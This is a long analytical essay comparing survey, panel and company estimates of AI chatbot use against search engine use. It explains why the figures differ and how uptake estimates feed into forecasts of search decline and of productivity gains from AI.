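The highest figures for young people come from a 2025 survey of 1,000 people by the marketing agency Fractl and Search Engine Land. MarketingProfs' *Generative AI impact on search behavior* reports that 69% of those aged 18 to 24 said they "regularly" used Google to search for information and 66% said they regularly used chatbots. These shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of this group must regularly use both. Among all respondents the shares were 77% and 49%, so at least 26% regularly use both. One person may call three times a day regular and another three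 times a month, so the similar shares among young people don't mean that they ask Google and chatbots equally many questions.

### Asking people whether they search less

In September 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, asked 1,088 of its subscribers about their searching since generative AI arrived. Search Engine Roundtable's *55% Are Using Traditional Search Like Google Less Since Gen AI Products* (2024) reports the result as 77% searching less. But the reporter it quotes described the 77% as using chatbots instead of Google "for some queries". That description includes someone who takes one question in fifty to ChatGPT and searches almost as much as before. In a similar poll on X, with 917 votes, the figure was 55%. The 22-point gap may reflect the readers each outlet attracts, the different answer options, or both.

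Even if the 77% figure were reliable, we could infer little from it about Google's search volume. If everyone searched equally often and 77% of people moved one search in twenty to a chatbot, total searches would fall by about 4%. If those people moved half their searches, the total would fall by 38.5%.

Higher Visibility, a marketing agency, asked 1,500 US users a broader question twice in 2025. MarTech's *ChatGPT, AI tools gain traction as Google Search slips* reports that 35% said in August that they had changed how they search, up from 28% in February. They could have started using ChatGPT, but also TikTok or Google's own AI Mode. Over the same six months, Google's share of general information searches fell from 73% to 66.9%. Because this figure comes from a survey, it is presumably the share of people who picked Google for such searches, so the drop of 6 points doesn't mean that 6% of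 searches disappeared.

Orbit Media's *The AI-Search Adoption Survey* (2026) asked 1,110 people across all 50 US states directly about switching to AI chat. Preference for AI chat as a research tool had risen since 2025, while preference for search had fallen. This supports the view that chatbots are replacing search, though again the survey did not count searches.

Students have given the most detailed answers about what chatbots replaced. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) surveyed 862 engineering students in 2024 and asked the roughly 650 who used chatbots at least occasionally what they used them for. Of these, 55.7% said they used them to replace search engines, 52.1% to replace textbooks and documentation, and 27.4% to replace office hours, emails to the professor or course forums. Students could give several answers,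 and one question to a chatbot might replace a search, a textbook chapter or an email.

### What people can report that logs leave out

Pew's question covers any device, so a person who uses only the ChatGPT app counts as a user. In the same survey, 38% of employed adults said they use chatbots for tasks at work.

Bain asked people when they would choose a chatbot instead of a search engine. The most common answer was to make sense of a complex topic (53% of users), followed by step-by-step instructions (47%), brainstorming (45%) and quick factual questions (45%). The first two fit Padilla and colleagues' finding that long searches and questions fell most. Without chatbots, people would probably have used Google for quick factual questions but mostly not for brainstorming, although Bain asked about it as an alternative to searching.

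Of the 51% of adults who told Pew they don't use chatbots, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worries about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers. Two-thirds said they were not too likely or not at all likely to start within a year. If they don't, chatbots will replace more searches mainly because existing users ask them more questions, and most of the change won't show up in measures of how many people use chatbots, such as Pew's 49%.

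### How memory and wording distort the answers

People are poor at estimating their own use of technology. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of the time their device had logged. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises research in which Facebook users overestimated the time they spent on the site but underestimated how often they visited. If chatbot users do the same, they will understate the number of questions they ask, which is what matters for displacement.

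A few researchers have compared what people say about their AI use with records of it. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and colleagues collected up to 90 days of Chrome browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. Visits to AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. The public's estimates of their own AI use correlated only moderately with the records. Part of that mismatch may come from gaps in the records, because someone who accurately reported using ChatGPT every day on a phone would show no AI visits in Chrome on a laptop.

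*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked people what they used chatbots for and then examined chat histories they donated. It focused on subjective personal questions, such as requests for judgement or guidance. When such questions were among a person's three most common uses in the records, the person had ranked them in their bottom three or left them out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Surveys that ask people to rank their uses may therefore make chatbots look more like search engines than they are.

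Individual errors can partly cancel out in a group. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares survey answers with exported ChatGPT histories at group level, without matching them person by person. It concludes that self-reports give a workable signal of how much people use ChatGPT, while logs better show how they use it.

Question wording can change a result as much as memory does. In August 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, or 25% in total. In February 2026, Pew instead asked chatbot users whether they ever used one to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of adults. News use almost certainly didn't halve in six months. Someone who has got news from a chatbot twice can choose "rarely" when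 it is offered, but may say no to a yes-or-no question. The Reuters Institute's 6% is a third figure for roughly the same behaviour in the same country.

The phrase "to search for information" is also vague. It might mean looking up yesterday's football scores, asking for an explanation of compound interest or finding a recipe for whatever is in the fridge. Pew reports that 86% of chatbot users say they use chatbots to search for information, while OpenAI finds that only about one message in five seeks information. These findings are compatible because Pew counts people who ever do it and OpenAI counts messages.

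### Who answers, and what they notice

Many surveys use online volunteers, who often differ from the population in how much they use AI. In Higher Visibility's August 2025 survey, 16% of respondents said they never used AI tools, while in Pew's random sample half a year later, 51% said they didn't use chatbots. "AI tools" is a broader term, but that can hardly explain a 35-point gap.

Prolific, where Agarwal and Sen recruited participants, attracts heavy chatbot users. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that 85% of 960 Prolific participants had used ChatGPT, while 44% of US adults told Pew they use it. The researchers suspect that their recruitment notice, titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", attracted people interested in the subject. But use was also high in a survey for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*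 (2026), where 63.4% of 500 Prolific respondents said in September 2026 that they used ChatGPT at least weekly. In February, 34% of Pew's sample used any chatbot several times a week or more.

Volunteers don't always use AI more. HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent generative AI use linked to increased depressive symptoms* describes a survey of 20,847 US adults, also not a random sample, in which 10.3% used AI at least daily in April and May 2025. Higher Visibility found daily use of 14% that February and 29.2% that August, which suggests about 20% in the spring. That is about twice the other survey's figure, though both surveys used large samples of Americans recruited online or as volunteers. Blank and colleagues note that people may also underreport their AI use because they think others disapprove of it.

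Some people don't realise they are using AI. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. Yet Google showed an AI Overview on about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so anyone who searches several times a day probably sees one every day. The 30% who told Pew they don't read AI summaries may scroll past them, or may read them without knowing what they are. Surveys are therefore a poor way to measure the use of AI answers in search results, but they work better for chatbots, which people have to open on purpose.

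### From half of adults to 8% of households

Pew's 49% and Comscore's 7.9% both describe Americans and AI chatbots but differ in almost every other respect. Changing one feature at a time shows roughly how much each difference matters.

| Measure | Share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ever use any chatbot, on any device, February 2026 | 49% | |
| Adults who ever use ChatGPT, February 2026 | 44% | −5 |
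| Adults who had ever used ChatGPT, February–March 2025 | 34% | −10 |
| Households that had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer, early 2025 | about 18% | −16 |
| Households that opened ChatGPT on a home computer in the peak month, October 2024 to July 2025 | 7.9% | −10 |

The 34% is from Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*, a survey of 5,123 adults conducted within the period of Comscore's data. The 18% is extrapolated from Blank and colleagues, who found that the share of households that had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer rose from 9.3% in late 2023 to 16.3% in late 2024. At that pace of 7 points a year, the share would reach about 18% by early March 2025. The 7.9% is the monthly peak that Shi and colleagues measured.

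The 10-point rise from 2025 to 2026 probably understates the growth, because the wording of the question changed. In 2025 Pew found that 34% had ever used ChatGPT, which includes people who had since stopped. The 2026 question would probably have produced a lower figure in 2025.

The 16 points attributed to device include use on phones and work computers, which the panel doesn't cover, but also any false answers to Pew and any differences between the people in the two samples. The panel also measures households rather than adults. A household counts if any member opens ChatGPT, so the household share should be higher than the share of individuals. Correcting for that would make the device gap larger.

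The last 10 points come from counting use in a single month instead of at any time since ChatGPT's launch. The size of this effect depends on the order of the steps. In Pew's 2026 survey, 34% of adults used a chatbot several times a week or more and 15% less often, so switching from "ever" to "in a month" would remove at most 15 of the 49 points. On home computers, the same switch removes more than half of the users, perhaps because many people use ChatGPT mainly on a phone and only occasionally on a laptop. Starting with the period would therefore assign more of the gap to the device.

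Browsing data that Pew bought for March 2025 fall between the two extremes. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) reports that 13% of the 900 adults whose Google clicks Pew also studied visited the website of a chatbot or similar AI tool that month, and 20% of those aged 18 to 29 did. The 13% figure is higher than Comscore's partly because it includes Gemini, Perplexity and other services, but it leaves out apps and most work devices. Pew started with 1,254 people and kept those who were still active in the panel, agreed to share their data and browsed that month, so the sample may be more at ease with technology than most people.

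Google use is a rough check on how much the Comscore panel misses. Only about 49% of the panel's households searched on Google in a typical month, although nearly every American who is online uses a search engine. If the panel misses half of Google's users and half of ChatGPT's, its 7.9% figure for ChatGPT corresponds to about 16% of households. The true share was probably higher, because chatbot use happens on phones even more than search does. Monthly use above 16% is consistent with 34% of adults having ever tried ChatGPT, so the comparison gives no sign that many people falsely told Pew they had used a chatbot.

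## Why the estimates differ

Most of the published figures measure different things, so many of them can be true at once.

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Compared with | People and devices | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | Datos, reported by PPC Land | Visits to AI tools | All webpage visits | US, EU and UK, desktops | January–March 2026 |
| 4% | Datos and SparkToro | Chatbot conversations | Searches on search engines | US, desktops | October–December 2025 |
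| 4% | Stox, Peec | ChatGPT prompts that seek information | Google searches | Worldwide, all devices | Prompts from July 2025, Google total from early 2025 |
| 12% | Stox | ChatGPT prompts of a kind people used to take to Google | Google searches | Worldwide, all devices | As above |
| 18% | Stox | All ChatGPT prompts | Google searches | Worldwide, all devices | As above |
| 20% | OpenAI, reported by Schwartz | "Search-like" ChatGPT queries | Google queries | Not stated | November 2026 |
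| 34% | Graphite | Sessions on five chatbots, including apps | Visits to search engines, without apps | US, phones and desktops | October–December 2025 |
| 56% | Graphite | As above | As above | Worldwide, phones and desktops | October–December 2025 |
| 95% | Similarweb, reported by Southern | ChatGPT users who also visit Google | All ChatGPT users | Web visitors, without apps | September 2025 and May 2026 |
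| Down 22% | Padilla and colleagues | Weekly searches by people who took up a chatbot at least 20 weeks earlier | People who took one up later | US, home computers | 2022–2023 |
| Down 39% | Shi and colleagues | Weekly searches by households that took up ChatGPT 20 to 30 weeks earlier | Households that took it up later | US, home computers | October 2024–July 2025 |
| No detectable change | Shi and colleagues | Weekly searches by ChatGPT households that gained web search | Gemini households | US, home computers | Expansion of February 2025, followed to July |

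The 95% overlap describes who uses both services, and the last three rows describe how searching changed, so those figures can't contradict each other. The volume ratios in the other rows appear to estimate the same quantity, and the remaining disagreement comes from how each analyst calculated them.

### Prompts, sessions and people

A single set of records can produce very different ratios. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Shi and colleagues counted 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 61.7 million Google queries on US home computers, a ratio of 0.7%. Over the same months, 56,578 households used ChatGPT and 291,747 searched on Google, a ratio of 19%. The ratios differ because the average Google household made 211 queries, while the average ChatGPT household had only 7 sessions. If each session held four messages, the ratio of messages to queries would be 2.7%.

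The choice between sessions and questions also explains most of the gap between 18% and 56%. A ChatGPT visit holds about two prompts and a Google visit about six searches, so Graphite's ratio becomes

56% × 2/6 = 19%

when it compares questions. Stox reached 18% by dividing prompts by searches directly.

Counting sessions can also hide growth, because people may send more prompts in each one. Goodwin reports that, in Similarweb's data, the average number of prompts per session in Google's AI Mode more than doubled between January and October 2026.

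Search sessions can fall without a similar fall in the number of users. In an experiment that Southern describes, Stephanie Wang and colleagues recruited 1,100 US Chrome users and sent all of one group's Google searches to AI Mode for a week. That group's search sessions fell by about 0.92 a day, or 23%, from an average of 4.0, and the average session lasted 0.43 minutes longer. A monthly count of Google's users would probably have shown little change.

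### The total in the denominator

The "under 2%" figure is AI tools' share of all desktop activity. In December 2025, AI tools had 0.77% of US desktop activity and search engines had roughly 10%, according to PPC Land, so AI tools had about 7.7% as much activity as search engines. In the quarterly Datos series, which runs higher, the shares for the second quarter of 2026 were 1.83% and 10.52%, which puts AI tools at 17% of search.

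Some analysts also include chatbots in the denominator. Graphite estimates that ChatGPT has 20% of search-related traffic worldwide, counting ChatGPT itself in the total and excluding prompts that don't ask for information or advice. Google, including Gemini, has 71%, so ChatGPT's traffic is 28% (20/71) of Google's. OpenAI's 20% is a ratio to Google, equivalent to 17% (0.2/1.2) of the two services combined. Similarweb also reports 20%, but as the ratio of chatbot visitors to search engine visitors, so the three figures match by coincidence.

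Google's share depends just as heavily on which sites are counted. In March 2026 it had 94.3% of US desktop searches made on search engines (PPC Land's report of the Datos figures). Across the 41 sites that Datos and SparkToro studied, including shops and social networks, it had 73.7% in late 2025, down from 77.1% at the start of that year. PPC Land reports that the gains went to Amazon, Bing, YouTube and many smaller sites. ChatGPT's share also shrank slightly, although its volume grew.

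### Apps and phones

Graphite estimates that only 17% of chatbot use worldwide takes place on the web, and 25% in the United States. Leaving out apps would cut the worldwide ratio from 56% to 9.5% (56 × 0.17) and the US ratio from 34% to 8.5% (34 × 0.25). Nearly all the difference between the two ratios therefore comes from the app data, which Graphite couldn't check.

The web part of Graphite's estimate looks sound. Its 45 billion monthly sessions imply about 7.7 billion on the web in late 2025, and Similarweb later published an average of 9.5 billion for the year to May 2026, according to eMarketer's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*. The app part has only indirect support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025 and that its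 users spent 17 minutes a day in it that November. People clearly use the app heavily, but downloads and minutes don't give a number of sessions.

Correcting for phones also brings the Datos figure of 4% close to the company totals. Because desktop panels miss more chatbot use than searches, their ratio needs multiplying by about 4/3. Datos also counted each conversation as one search. With four messages per conversation, the ratio of messages to searches is

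4% × 4/3 × 4 = 21%,

compared with Stox's 18% for all prompts. The match is rough, because Datos covers all AI tools in one country and Stox covers ChatGPT worldwide, and the four messages come from a different panel. Still, the desktop panel and the company totals plausibly describe the same behaviour.

### Which prompts count as searches

Stox's estimates of 18%, 12% and 4% differ only in which prompts count as searches. More data on volume could not settle which estimate is right, because the disagreement is over what people would once have typed into Google.

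OpenAI's web-search rule, as The Verge reported it, is less stable than Stox's judgement, though it looks more objective. Semrush's figures for the share of ChatGPT sessions using web search range from 15% to 66.3% (MediaPost). If those shares applied to prompts, ChatGPT's July 2025 search volume would equal between 2.7% and 12% of Google's.

The rule can even reverse a trend. Semrush's share fell from 46% in late 2024 to 34.5% in February 2026, so prompts would have had to grow by a third (46/34.5) to keep the number of web-search questions level. If prompts grew by less than that, OpenAI could have reported a decline in searching even though people sent more prompts.

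### The date

Chatbot use is growing so fast that a year-old ratio is out of date. In the monthly Datos series, AI tools' share of US desktop activity rose from 0.41% in January 2025 to 0.93% in March 2026. Stox's 12% estimate uses prompts from July 2025, and growth in ChatGPT's weekly users alone would raise it to about 20% by autumn 2026.

The Google total that analysts use is also ageing, as it dates from early 2025. If Google's searches have since grown by 10% a year, they reached about 16.3 billion a day by November 2026, up from 13.7 billion. In that case, if OpenAI divided its new count by the old Google total, its 20% estimate should be about 17%.

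Growth rates also depend on the country and the unit measured. Graphite found that worldwide chatbot sessions had been flat since July 2025, while US sessions in December 2025 were four times those of a year earlier. In Similarweb's data, web visits to AI services rose by 70% in the year to May 2026 (eMarketer), but the number of visitors rose by 57% (Salience). Visits grew faster because the average visitor made about 8% more of them (1.70/1.57).

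### Time since adoption

The 39% fall belongs to the last of three windows in Shi and colleagues' data. Set against the households' earlier average of 35.3 searches a week, the changes were +25% in the first four weeks, −16% in the next 16 and −39% in the 11 after that. Over all 31 weeks the average is

(4 × 8.8 − 16 × 5.7 − 11 × 13.8) / 31 = −6.7 searches a week,

or −19%. A researcher could honestly report any of the four percentages.

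The time since people started using ChatGPT also affects estimates for the whole market. If people took it up at a steady rate over the past 31 weeks, some would be in their first month and searching more, and the average change in searches among all of them would be about −19% today. The 39% drop applies only once most users have used ChatGPT for at least five months.

### The comparison group

Shi and colleagues' estimates of the effect of gaining web search depended on the comparison group. They ranged from a 9.4% fall relative to people who used no chatbot to no detectable change relative to Gemini users.

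That pattern should lower confidence in the 39%, which comes from comparing early adopters with later ones, but the finding of no change doesn't refute it. The two estimates concern very different amounts of extra use. Adopting ChatGPT meant having at least one session a week for three weeks, while gaining web search added only 0.117 sessions a week. If one session a week goes with 13.8 fewer searches, and the fall is proportional to the number of sessions, then 0.117 sessions would go with about 1.6 fewer searches. The study could not have detected that, since its plausible range ran from 3.7 fewer to 3.7 more. The calculation is crude because the session count misses most use by people without accounts, but a real effect of adoption could easily produce both results.

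### From one adopter to the whole market

Large falls among adopters can coexist with a growing total because adopters may be few. Suppose N people would each make s searches a week on average without chatbots. A share a of them take up a chatbot. Before doing so they search k times as much as the average person, and afterwards they cut their searches by a fraction f. Each adopter then makes f × k × s fewer searches, and there are a × N adopters. Dividing the total loss by the N × s searches that everyone would have made gives

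market-wide fall = a × f × k.

Shi and colleagues studied 1,008 adopters in a panel of 45,386 households, so the adopter share a is 2.2%. With a 39% fall in adopters' searches, and assuming they had searched as much as everyone else before the fall (k = 1), the panel's total searches fall by 2.2% × 39%, or 0.9%.

| Who has adopted | a | f | k | Market-wide fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' adopters | 2.2% | 39% | 1 | 0.9% |
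| Padilla and colleagues' adopters | 2.7% | 22% | 4.1 | 2.4% |
| Every household that opened ChatGPT in Comscore's peak month | 7.9% | 39% | 1 | 3% |
| The same, if they search twice as much as average | 7.9% | 39% | 2 | 6% |
| Everyone who told Pew they use a chatbot several times a week or more | 34% | 22% | 1 | 7% |
| The same, with the larger fall | 34% | 39% | 1 | 13% |

The 3% is probably too high for the middle of 2025, since many of those households opened ChatGPT only occasionally. A loss of that size would not be visible in Google's totals. If searches would otherwise have grown by 5%, they would still have grown by 1.9% (1.05 × 0.97).

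k matters a lot early in adoption and less later. Padilla and colleagues' adopters searched about four times as much as the average panel member. As more people take up chatbots, k has to move towards 1, because once everyone has adopted, adopters and the general population are the same group.

The losses in the last two rows should be easier to see, but Google reports yearly growth, which reflects only the losses added that year. Suppose regular users rose from 24% to 34% of people in twelve months, all of them searching 39% less. The total loss would rise from 9.4% to 13.3%, leaving searches at 95.7% (0.867/0.906) of what they would have been with no new adopters. With underlying growth of 5%, Google could still report a rise of about 0.5% despite the 13.3% loss, and with underlying growth of 10% it could report 5%. Follow-up questions in AI Mode would add to either number.

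The 13% should not be treated as an estimate, however. It applies a fall measured on the home computers of at most 366 early-adopting households to a third of American adults, many of whom took up chatbots later and use them mainly on phones. It also assumes that ChatGPT caused the whole fall.

### Conflicts that remain

Converting the estimates to the same units removes most of the conflict between the 18% and the 56%, and between the "under 2%" and the ratios that compare AI tools with search. The 12% is consistent with OpenAI's 20% if OpenAI used a broad definition of a search. Other estimates still disagree after the conversion.

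Two panels of US desktop computers differ on how many people use ChatGPT. In the Datos panel, 25% of desktop users visited it in January 2025 (PPC Land). In Comscore's, the share of households using it in a month peaked at 7.9% over the ten months to July. Part of the gap arises because many Comscore households hardly use their computers, and only 49% searched on Google in a typical month. Among those that did, ChatGPT's reach would be at most 7.9/49, or 16%, which is still well below 25%, so the panels have probably recruited different kinds of people. The estimated market-wide fall in search is proportional to the share of adopters, so the choice of panel can change the estimate by half or more.

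The formula can also test whether chatbots explain why searches per desktop user fell nearly 20% in the United States but only 2% to 3% in Europe (MarTech's *Google searches per U.S. user down nearly 20%*). During 2025, ChatGPT's share of desktop users varied by 12 points in both regions. If all 12 points were new adopters who cut their searches by 39%, searches per user would have fallen by 4.7% in each region. Europe's fall was somewhat smaller, which is plausible because not every visitor is a regular user, but the American fall was about four times as large as predicted. If adopters searched more than average, the predicted fall would be larger in both regions and would fit Europe worse. Something else must have caused most of the American decline.

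Semrush and Similarweb also disagree about how often ChatGPT uses the web, and their estimates show opposite trends. Analysts can't reconcile the estimates by calculation because neither company has published enough about how it detects a web search.

### Do publishers' interests explain the numbers?

Nearly everyone who publishes these figures gains something from them, but whether a figure is high or low is a poor guide to who published it. Semrush sells marketers tools for both search and AI, and it owns Datos, whose data give the lowest widely quoted share. Rand Fishkin, who works with Datos on its reports, called it "shocking" that AI tools still receive less than 2% of visits. Ahrefs, which also sells marketing software, published Stox's 12% estimate in the same article as the finding that Google sends websites 190 times as much traffic as ChatGPT does. Peec sells analytics for AI search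 and did revise a small number upwards, but it was right to object to a figure based on 24 clicks from ChatGPT for every 4,135 from Google (Peec's *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT*).

Some research groups have weakened their own main findings. Graphite's chief executive says its study began with a suspicion that claims about AI's size were exaggerated. Graphite found the opposite, but in November 2026 it stopped comparing chatbots with search engines because it could no longer do so reliably (Southern). Shi and colleagues revised their estimated fall from 9.4% to zero when they changed their comparison group.

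Choices of method also change the estimates much more than a modest bias would. Switching the denominator from all web activity to search multiplies a figure by about ten, including apps multiplies it by four to six, and counting sessions instead of questions multiplies it by three. A publisher with a stake in the result can therefore get the answer it prefers by choosing among honest measures, without falsifying anything.

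Companies' commercial interests show more clearly in how they interpret their data. Graphite adds chatbot sessions that resemble searching to visits to search engines, finds that the total grew by 26% between early 2023 and late 2025, and concludes that chatbots have made "the pie" bigger without taking anything from search. But the total can grow even if chatbots replace some searches. If there were 100 search visits in 2023, and 100 search visits plus 26 chatbot sessions in 2025, the total grew by 26%. If search visits would have reached 110 without chatbots, chatbots still replaced 10 of them. Similarweb draws the same conclusion from its overlap figure. Both companies sell to search marketers, who would find that conclusion reassuring.

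Readers can check most of the trade estimates by changing one assumption, such as replacing Stox's 65% with 24%. The two exceptions are the claims by OpenAI and Google, the companies with the most at stake. OpenAI has not said which Google total it used to calculate its one-fifth figure, and Google has not said how fast its queries are growing or how it counts a conversation in AI Mode.

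## What uptake figures do to forecasts of economic impact

In February 2024 the research company Gartner predicted that traditional search volume would fall 25% by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other AI assistants. Chatbots did become very widely used, but search did not collapse. Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity face the same difficulty, because the number of people who use a tool is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

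### Two forecasts about search

Google said in October 2026 that its queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Google handles roughly 90% of searches, so even if every rival engine had lost all its users since 2024, total volume would have fallen by only about 10%. If AI Mode doesn't count as traditional search, excluding it removes another 6.8% of Google's searches, by Similarweb's estimate. Together, the two adjustments give a fall of 16% if Google's total hasn't grown, and less if it has.

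Gartner's forecast looks more plausible if it means that search volume would be 25% lower than it would have been without chatbots, since demand for search would otherwise have grown, but it still seems too high. If regular chatbot users cut their searching by 39%, the largest fall in the before-and-after studies, 64% of all searchers would have to be regular users to produce that reduction (0.25/0.39). In February 2026, 34% of US adults told Pew they used a chatbot several times a week or more.

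Gartner's forecast would be true if it referred only to searches that return just ordinary results. Google showed an AI Overview on about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so those searches have probably fallen by well over 25%. But Google's redesign caused that fall, not the chatbots Gartner had blamed.

Semrush forecast in 2025 that websites would get more visitors from AI search than from traditional search in 2028. It studied marketing topics, whose readers probably use chatbots more than most people do. The forecast date is also very sensitive to the growth rate. In June 2025 Google sent the top 1,000 websites 169 times as many visits as AI platforms did, so AI visits would have to grow 169-fold relative to Google's to match them.

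| Assumed yearly change | When AI visits overtake Google's |
|---|---|
| AI visits triple and Google's fall 34%, as Chartbeat's publishers saw in 2025 | Late 2028 |
| AI visits triple and Google's stay level | Early 2030 |
| AI visits grow 70%, as visits to AI services did in the year to May 2026, and Google's stay level | Early 2035 |

Only the most extreme assumptions produce a date close to Semrush's. They also require news publishers' losses to spread to every kind of website and continue for three more years.

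### Estimates of AI use at work

Estimates of AI use at work vary as widely as those of chatbot and search use. Recent ones range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

The lowest figure comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording added about 8 points, more than the previous two years of growth. A tabulation of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, shows the share rising to 24.6% by early October 2026.

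Surveys of workers produce higher figures. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, found that 40.5% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for work in August 2026. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults that summer for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month.

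Managers and executives tend to give the highest uptake figures. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reports that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's regional surveys used AI in August 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used it. The consulting firm McKinsey found uptake of nearly nine in ten in a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, more than a third of whom work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares McKinsey's figure with one from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, which found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its data paid for an AI product in September 2026.

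| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% | To 4 October 2026 |
| Harvard University | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Lazer and colleagues | US workers | AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Summer 2026 |
| Benaich, from Ramp data | US businesses in Ramp's sample | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% | September 2026 |
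| Liberty Street Economics | Service firms in the New York Fed's region | AI for more than information search | 61% | August 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Executives report that the firm uses AI | 69% | Published February 2026 |
| Benaich, from McKinsey data | Respondents in 97 countries | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% | May–June 2026 |

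The New York Fed does not count a firm as an AI user if its staff use AI only to look things up. If an accountant asks ChatGPT about tax rules instead of googling them, Harvard's tracker counts the accountant as an AI user, but the New York Fed does not count the firm unless someone there also uses AI for something else.

Allen (2026), a Federal Reserve economist, compared three of the US surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. He found that at the end of 2025, 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. The last figure comes from the Atlanta Fed's survey of senior executives, which weights firms by number of employees.

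These three numbers can describe the same economy. A hypothetical town has nine firms with 10 workers each and one with 200. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it. In this town, 10% of firms use AI, 69% of workers (200 of 290) are at a firm that uses it, and 34% (100 of 290) use it themselves. The United States resembles this town in that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers (Allen).

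Allen thinks differences in sampling and unit of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, suggests that these differences explain less of the disagreement than Allen thinks. It reports that weighting the Census results by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%.

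Most of the gap must therefore come from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen mentions that Census respondents may think the question covers only substantial uses, which the survey originally set out to measure, and that executives may feel pressure to report using AI. Evidence from Europe also suggests that Americans answer the Census survey cautiously. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the share of European firms using AI for any business purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in a similar way, its figure less than doubled.

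Generative AI use looks much smaller when measured in hours than in users. According to Harvard's tracker, American workers spent 5.3% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2026 and saved 2.1% of hours by doing so. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it.

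### How uptake enters a productivity forecast

The most cited cautious forecast comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It estimates the effect on total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy-wide gain is the share of the economy those tasks represent multiplied by the average cost saving on them:

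4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years.

Each of those inputs is the product of two other figures. Acemoglu combined an estimate that 19.9% of tasks, by value, are exposed to AI with an estimate that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years, which gives 4.6%. Experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs on a task by about 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, which gives 14.4%. An earlier version of the paper used a labour share of 57% and arrived at 0.71%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Acemoglu lowered the 0.71% to 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn.

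The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling the task share to 9.2% doubles the gain to 1.3%. Doubling the cost saving would also double the gain, and evidence on that saving varies too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives typical productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled studies and 15% to 30% in real workplaces. If we treat these gains as labour cost savings, the forecast is 0.4% to 0.7% for the real-world range and 1.5% for the top of the controlled range.

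Economists using this formula have reached very different answers. In a 2024 paper, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate was about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly what Acemoglu, in his paper from the same year, expected over a decade. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap to the two papers' input assumptions.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts a GDP gain of 19.9% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's 0.66%. It replaces his 27% saving with results from new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and assumes that models will keep improving, which brings the average productivity boost for the decade to 175%. The higher boost alone would raise Acemoglu's result to about 4.3%.

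The rest seems to come from the task share. Multiplying the 19.9% of tasks that are exposed by 175% and a labour share of 57% gives 19.9%, so the calculation appears to assume that firms will use AI for every exposed task, rather than only the 23% that Acemoglu thought would be profitable. The 175% is also a gain in output per hour, not a cost saving. Someone who gets 175% more done in an hour needs 1/2.75 of the original time for the same work, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the estimate to about 7%.

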